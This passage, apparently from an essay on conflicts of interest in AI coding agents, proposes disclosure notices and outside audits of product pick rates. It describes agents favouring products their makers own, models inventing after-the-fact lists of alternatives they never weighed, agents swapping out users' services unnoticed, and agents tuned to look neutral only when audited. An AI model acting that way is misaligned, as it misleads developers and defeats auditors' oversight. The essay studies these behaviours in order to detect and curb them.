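> The agent installed PostgreSQL, hosted by Harborbase, because several clerks will edit orders at once over a network, according to the request. Before installing it, the agent considered SQLite, which is simpler but allows only one writer at a time, and MySQL, which would also work. It did not compare other hosting companies. The maker of this agent owns part of Harborbase. The agent's training data ends in January 2026, and it did not search the web for newer products or current prices.

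The notice helps developers see which of the two choices to question. The request supports choosing PostgreSQL, but nothing in it supports choosing Harborbase, which is also the product with the commercial tie.

In the disclosure, the model should write only the reason for the recommendation and the comparison with other tools. Models may not know who owns which product, particularly after a recent purchase, so the agent's maker would have to keep a list of its ties to vendors and have the software insert the relevant line. The software also records whether the agent searched the web, and the maker knows when the training data ends, so the model doesn't need to write those parts either.

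The comparison is truthful only if the agent makes it before installing anything. A model asked afterwards which alternatives it considered can easily list three databases that it never weighed. Comparing first may also improve the choice, as it did when Twist and colleagues had models rank languages before writing code. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up to the sponsored flight test, offers further support. The most effective short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by an average factor of 47 in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

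An agent's maker would have to decide which ties are worth reporting. Anthropic has close ties to Amazon and Google, and OpenAI to Microsoft, so a notice about every partnership would appear beside nearly every recommendation of a major cloud provider. Ownership, payment for placement and a share of the resulting sales are more likely to matter to a developer. It is harder to report when vendors optimize their content for AI models without paying the agent's maker, because the maker rarely knows about it, but the notice could link to any vendor pages the model read.

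### Objections to notices

Critics can object that a model does not know why it picked PostgreSQL. The clerks may be a good reason for the choice without having affected it, if the model would have picked PostgreSQL for a single user too. This objection defeats any notice that claims to report the cause. The notice above gives a justification, which the developer can check against the request and PostgreSQL's documentation. Its more mechanical lines do not depend on the model's knowledge of itself, though they can still be wrong if the company supplies false information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise the same difficulty about disclosures of purpose, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

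People may also ignore the notice. Agents already produce long reports, and a new web application can install hundreds of packages, so people would soon stop reading the notices if every package had one. It would make more sense for the agent to show a notice only for choices that are hard to reverse, such as databases, hosting, authentication and payments, and to wait for approval when its maker has a tie to the product. Waiting would slow the work and defeat some of the purpose of using an agent, but most projects involve only a few such choices.

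A notice can be useful even when most developers skip it. If a company has to publish its ties in a standard form, a journalist, a competitor or a regulator can check them. Some problems can be detected without an explanation from the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people usually accepted code in which a model had replaced the service they were using. A simple program could list every replacement by comparing the services in the code before and after an edit.

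Companies may resist disclosure unless a rule also binds their competitors, because disclosure can reduce trust in them. Participants who read the political chatbot's instructions supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. In the book study, after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had been exposed to active promotion.

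### Auditing pick rates from outside

Salvi and colleagues call for independent audits of system prompts and model behaviour. For technical advice, an auditor could send agents a fixed set of requests each month and publish how often the agents pick each product. This audit would not depend on models' self-reports or on developers reading notices.

Suppose an agent's maker buys a company that sells feature flags. Before the purchase, its agent picks the product in 10% of answers, and so do three agents from unconnected companies. A year later, the maker's agent picks it in 30% and the others in 14%. The product may have improved or become better known, which would explain a rise of about 4 points everywhere. The remaining increase is:

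(30 − 10) − (14 − 10) = 16 percentage points

This method is better than a single comparison between agents because it removes differences that existed before the purchase. Ong compared Codex with Claude Code only after OpenAI had bought Statsig, so the results cannot show whether Codex already preferred Statsig before then.

The 16 points still would not show whether the maker had promoted the product deliberately or by accident. A regulator with access to the company's records could investigate further, and the company could publish its own explanation. The figure also would not show that developers received worse advice, unless independent experts had judged which product suited each request.

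The auditor's interests matter too. Some of Amplifying's customers, for example, make the tools it measures. A public auditor would need funding from elsewhere. It would also have to keep some of its requests secret, so that companies could not train their agents to be neutral only when audited.
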